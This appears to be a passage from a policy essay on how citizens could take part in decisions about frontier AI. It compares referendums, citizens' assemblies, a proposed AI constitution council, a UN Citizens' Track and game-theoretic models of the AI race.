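Companies with enough money can also win referendums. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a Californian ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and 59 per cent of voters supported it. AI may make such campaigns more effective. The political scientist David Altman warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Voters in a referendum on superintelligence might rely on arguments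 that AI wrote for the companies building it.

Ireland combined a referendum with deliberation by a citizens' assembly. Starting in November 2016, 99 randomly selected citizens spent five weekends discussing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and most of them recommended removing it. Parliament studied their report, and in May 2018 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban. The assembly let a small group study the issue with experts in more depth than the whole electorate could, and the referendum provided the authority to change the constitution, which the assembly lacked. The process took 18 months, which is a long time in frontier AI.

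### A council of 100 Americans

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, wants citizens to choose AI models' constitutions, the written principles that companies such as Anthropic use in training. He notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) that polls are of limited use for this because they only broadly indicate how the public might judge different proposals. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), he proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years.

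The members would spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by experts in government and industry. They would then choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, non-profits, universities, and anyone else who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, would check the candidates for serious faults but not choose among them. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the council's three choices.

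No company would have to sell to the government, but Frazier expects few would give up the money. He also thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. This is a clever way to give the council some power, because the government would only be setting conditions as a customer.

However, the council would decide how a model should behave, not whether a company may train it. If a model escaped human control, it might well have stopped following its constitution, so a better constitution would offer limited protection. A company could also train a model on other principles and use it internally. Members who thought no constitution made the next model safe enough could not vote for that view, because their task would be to pick three constitutions.

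AI companies would help prepare the members' training and write some of the constitutions, so they could influence the council without bribing anyone. Critics could partly counter this influence by collecting signatures to submit their own constitution.

Frazier also discusses Facebook's earlier attempt to let users vote on company policies, which failed because of low turnout. In the last vote, in 2012, about 670,000 people took part and 88 per cent opposed the company's plans. But Facebook had promised to obey the result only if 30 per cent of its users voted, or about 300 million people, so it went ahead. A company risks little by promising a binding vote if the required turnout is unrealistically high.

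According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggest that an assembly of people from all over the world could replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. This assembly might be able to examine unreleased models and stop a training run, which Frazier's council could not do.

But OpenAI would have to agree, and the assembly would control only one company. Even an ordinary board struggled to control OpenAI. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to quit. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Strangers chosen by lot would probably find it even harder to withstand that kind of pressure.

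### Asking a billion people

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a three-tier global process. She would prefer to start with face-to-face assemblies in as many countries as possible, but she fears there may not be enough time, so her plan begins with the fastest method and replaces its results with better ones if time allows.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Several language models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution for AI within months. The results could be broken down by region, so that disagreements between, say, Europe and India would still be visible.

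In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. They could test the language models' reasons and replace parts of the text. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their conclusions would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore thinks the United Nations would be the natural body to convene the global assembly, and could ensure that the companies did not own a process they had started.

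Landemore admits that the first tier would have limited legitimacy, because the people who answered might not represent humanity. More than two billion people do not use the internet, and neither ChatGPT nor Google's Gemini is officially available in mainland China. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected this exclusion without discarding the constitutions.

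Her reply works only for decisions that people can correct later. If an unrepresentative consultation supported a temporary limit on AI, a later assembly could lift it, but if the consultation approved superintelligence and people then lost control, those it had excluded could not change the result. The first tier could therefore justify caution, but it would be a poor basis for approving superintelligence.

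The final constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. The United Nations adopted that declaration in 1948, and the two main treaties that turned it into binding law took effect in 1976, 28 years later, which is longer than people working on frontier AI expect to have.

Landemore hopes that penalties would work faster. States and companies that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable terms for buying chips. She thinks the United States would not want to risk this. That is doubtful, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Taiwan manufactures them and the Netherlands supplies machines essential for making them, so a coalition with both countries would have some leverage. But Taiwan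 relies on American military support and would be very reluctant to join.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The United Nations already has a forum where all 193 member states can discuss AI. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, so that governments could exchange good practice and build common approaches, according to the United Nations. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

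A group of British organisations wants to give the public a regular place in global negotiations on AI. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the group's plan for a Citizens' Track, which would connect local assemblies to those negotiations. Connected by Data, a campaign group that acts as the interim secretariat, has been designing a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies, according to the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI.

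*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) explains how the results would reach governments. The Dialogue would have "docking points", such as a place on the main agenda or a chance to comment before officials settle it. A transnational assembly would use these too. Afterwards, the organisers would tell participants what happened to their ideas, and affected communities would help check whether governments had kept any promises.

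Davies gives an encouraging example from Britain, where the Department for Education commissioned discussions about AI in schools in 2025 and teachers received a toolkit for them. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. The government changed its standards for AI in schools, which shows that local discussions can influence policy, but the change did not require anyone to give up a fortune or a military advantage.

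The Citizens' Track could consider whether a dangerous model should be built, because its supporters want human oversight to include decisions made before deployment. However, a docking point would let citizens be heard without giving them a vote. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes a more general difficulty with the Dialogue, which is that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The 193 governments could plausibly agree to protect children from harmful chatbots, but they seem unlikely to agree on a limit for frontier models.

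A transnational assembly on AI could build on an existing one. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others, and that its organisers planned to take up AI in early 2026. Its climate assembly brought together 100 people for more than 40 hours of learning. However, none of the three countries is home to a leading frontier AI company, so their support would not compel one to follow the assembly's decisions.

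Organisers can speed up assemblies in several ways. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to consider AI, which would save the months it takes to recruit a new assembly. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes assemblies chosen by lot that use AI but keep authority over it, which might also save time. Organisers could also run several citizens' juries at once. Ten juries working on different questions might finish in the time one jury would need for a single question. If several juries considered the same question separately and agreed, their answer would be harder to dismiss as a fluke.

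### Would rivals race ahead?

A country that waits for its citizens to decide could lose its lead to one that does not. President Trump told reporters in September that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, warns that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

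Landemore and Tang answer with a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he will chase the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gets by racing.

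Some made-up payoffs show how much trust this requires. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is yours.

| | Your rival paces | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the chance that your rival paces is *p*, pacing gives you 4*p* on average, and racing gives you 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is the better choice if *p* is more than two-thirds. If you are 80 per cent sure that your rival will pace, you expect 3.2 from pacing and 2.8 from racing, so pacing is better. If you are only 60 per cent sure, you expect 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so racing is better, even though you would both be better off if you both paced.

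Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. If you have four rivals and each is 90 per cent likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. That is just under two-thirds, so if a single defector spoils the outcome for everyone else, racing is your better choice even though each rival is very trustworthy.

If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, racing gives you 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than 4*p* however much you trust your rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Reassurance doesn't help here, because even if you were certain your rival would pace, you would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

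Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, but that depends on how dangerous people believe racing is. Suppose the lone racer gets 5 if all goes well and loses 5 in a disaster, and the other payoffs stay the same. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3 on average, as in the stag hunt. With a 5 per cent chance, it is worth 4.5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that, like Trump, expects the winner of the AI race to win everything will probably not see a stag hunt.

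The race between American companies is easier to stop than the race between countries, because Congress could fine a company that broke a limit, but nobody can fine the United States or China. If the expected fine cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to below 4, a company would do better by pacing together with its rivals. Landemore and Tang point out that the two races are connected, because American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding regulation.

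To address the race between countries, they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that rivals need verification and a witness they all find credible. Independent evaluators could inspect frontier systems and report whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace. The assembly would be the witness and could consider what the pace should be.

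Rival states may not need a citizens' assembly as a witness. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and sent their own inspectors to check on each other. China's government might also trust its own experts more than a panel of strangers. Chinese members might be afraid to criticise their government's AI programme, but without them the government would have even less reason to listen to the assembly.

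The assembly, with members from Malawi and Peru, could question a limit that the American and Chinese governments had agreed between themselves, which inspectors could not do. It would therefore contribute more convincingly to consent than to trust between rivals, and it would be worth having in either game.

### People chosen by lot or organised groups?

Some critics think panels chosen by lot are the wrong way to pursue democracy. They argue that people form most of their political opinions in groups such as unions, churches and parties, and gain power by staying organised. A panel treats its members as individuals without interests to defend, and it disbands after reporting. If a government ignores the report, nobody is left to organise a strike or threaten to vote the government out.

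France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows that a government can break its promises to a citizens' assembly. President Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", and in 2020 its 150 members made 149 proposals. The government dropped or weakened many of them, and the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The members had no union or party behind them to punish Macron politically for breaking his promise.

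The rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States show what organised groups can do. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about ten years over a new formula that would help determine who lived and who died. Their interests conflicted and they never fully agreed, but they had to keep dealing with one another, and eventually most of them could accept the result. Patel and Wilson mention a case in AI, where activism by Google's workers halted one of the company's military projects.

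These are good reasons not to rely on a panel alone, but relying on organised groups also has problems. AI companies are among the best organised groups in the debate, while a farmer in Malawi and a child in Ohio have hardly any organisation to speak for them. A lottery can at least select the farmer. Ten years of bargaining would also be much too slow. Groups accept losing an ordinary political fight partly because they can try again, which they could not do after a permanent loss of control.

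In 1976, Cambridge needed both organised scientists to raise the alarm about Harvard's laboratory and nine residents with no stake in the outcome to judge it.

### The proposals compared

The table shows how well each proposal meets the three-part standard for a public decision, how fast it could work, and whom it would include.

| Proposal | Information | Deliberation | Contestability | Speed | Who has a say |
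|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a national legislature | Can compel companies to give evidence | Good if hearings are balanced | Courts can enforce the law and hear challenges | Weeks to years | One country, through representatives |
| Referendum | Depends on the campaigns | Weak, unless an assembly meets first | Courts can review the measure | Months to years | Voters in one state or country |
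| Council of 100 | Briefings from government and industry | Good, but only about how models behave | Weak, since companies can opt out | Three months of briefing, then two-year terms | 100 Americans |
| Citizens on OpenAI's board | Potentially everything the company knows | Good if members have enough time | Strong over OpenAI, if the company accepts it | Fast once the assembly exists | People from around the world, for one company |
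| Three-tier plan | No guaranteed access to companies' evidence | Weak at first, good in the third tier | Reputation and possible penalties | Months for a draft, years for the rest | The world, with large gaps at first |
| Citizens' Track | Shared materials for local assemblies | Varies between communities | Can review promises but not block a model | Next UN session in May 2027 | Potentially communities in every country |
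| Assembly on the pace of AI | Reports from independent evaluators | Good if members have enough time | Depends on companies and states accepting its verdict | Probably months to set up | People from around the world |

Several of these proposals could work together. A law could forbid companies to train models beyond a stated level without permission. Before training began, a full-time assembly could spend 30 days recommending conditions, the legislature could have 60 days to vote on them, and a court could have another 30 to hear objections. This process would take four months, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. One approval could cover a class of models. The law could also let foreigners bring objections to the court, although they would still have no vote in the legislature.
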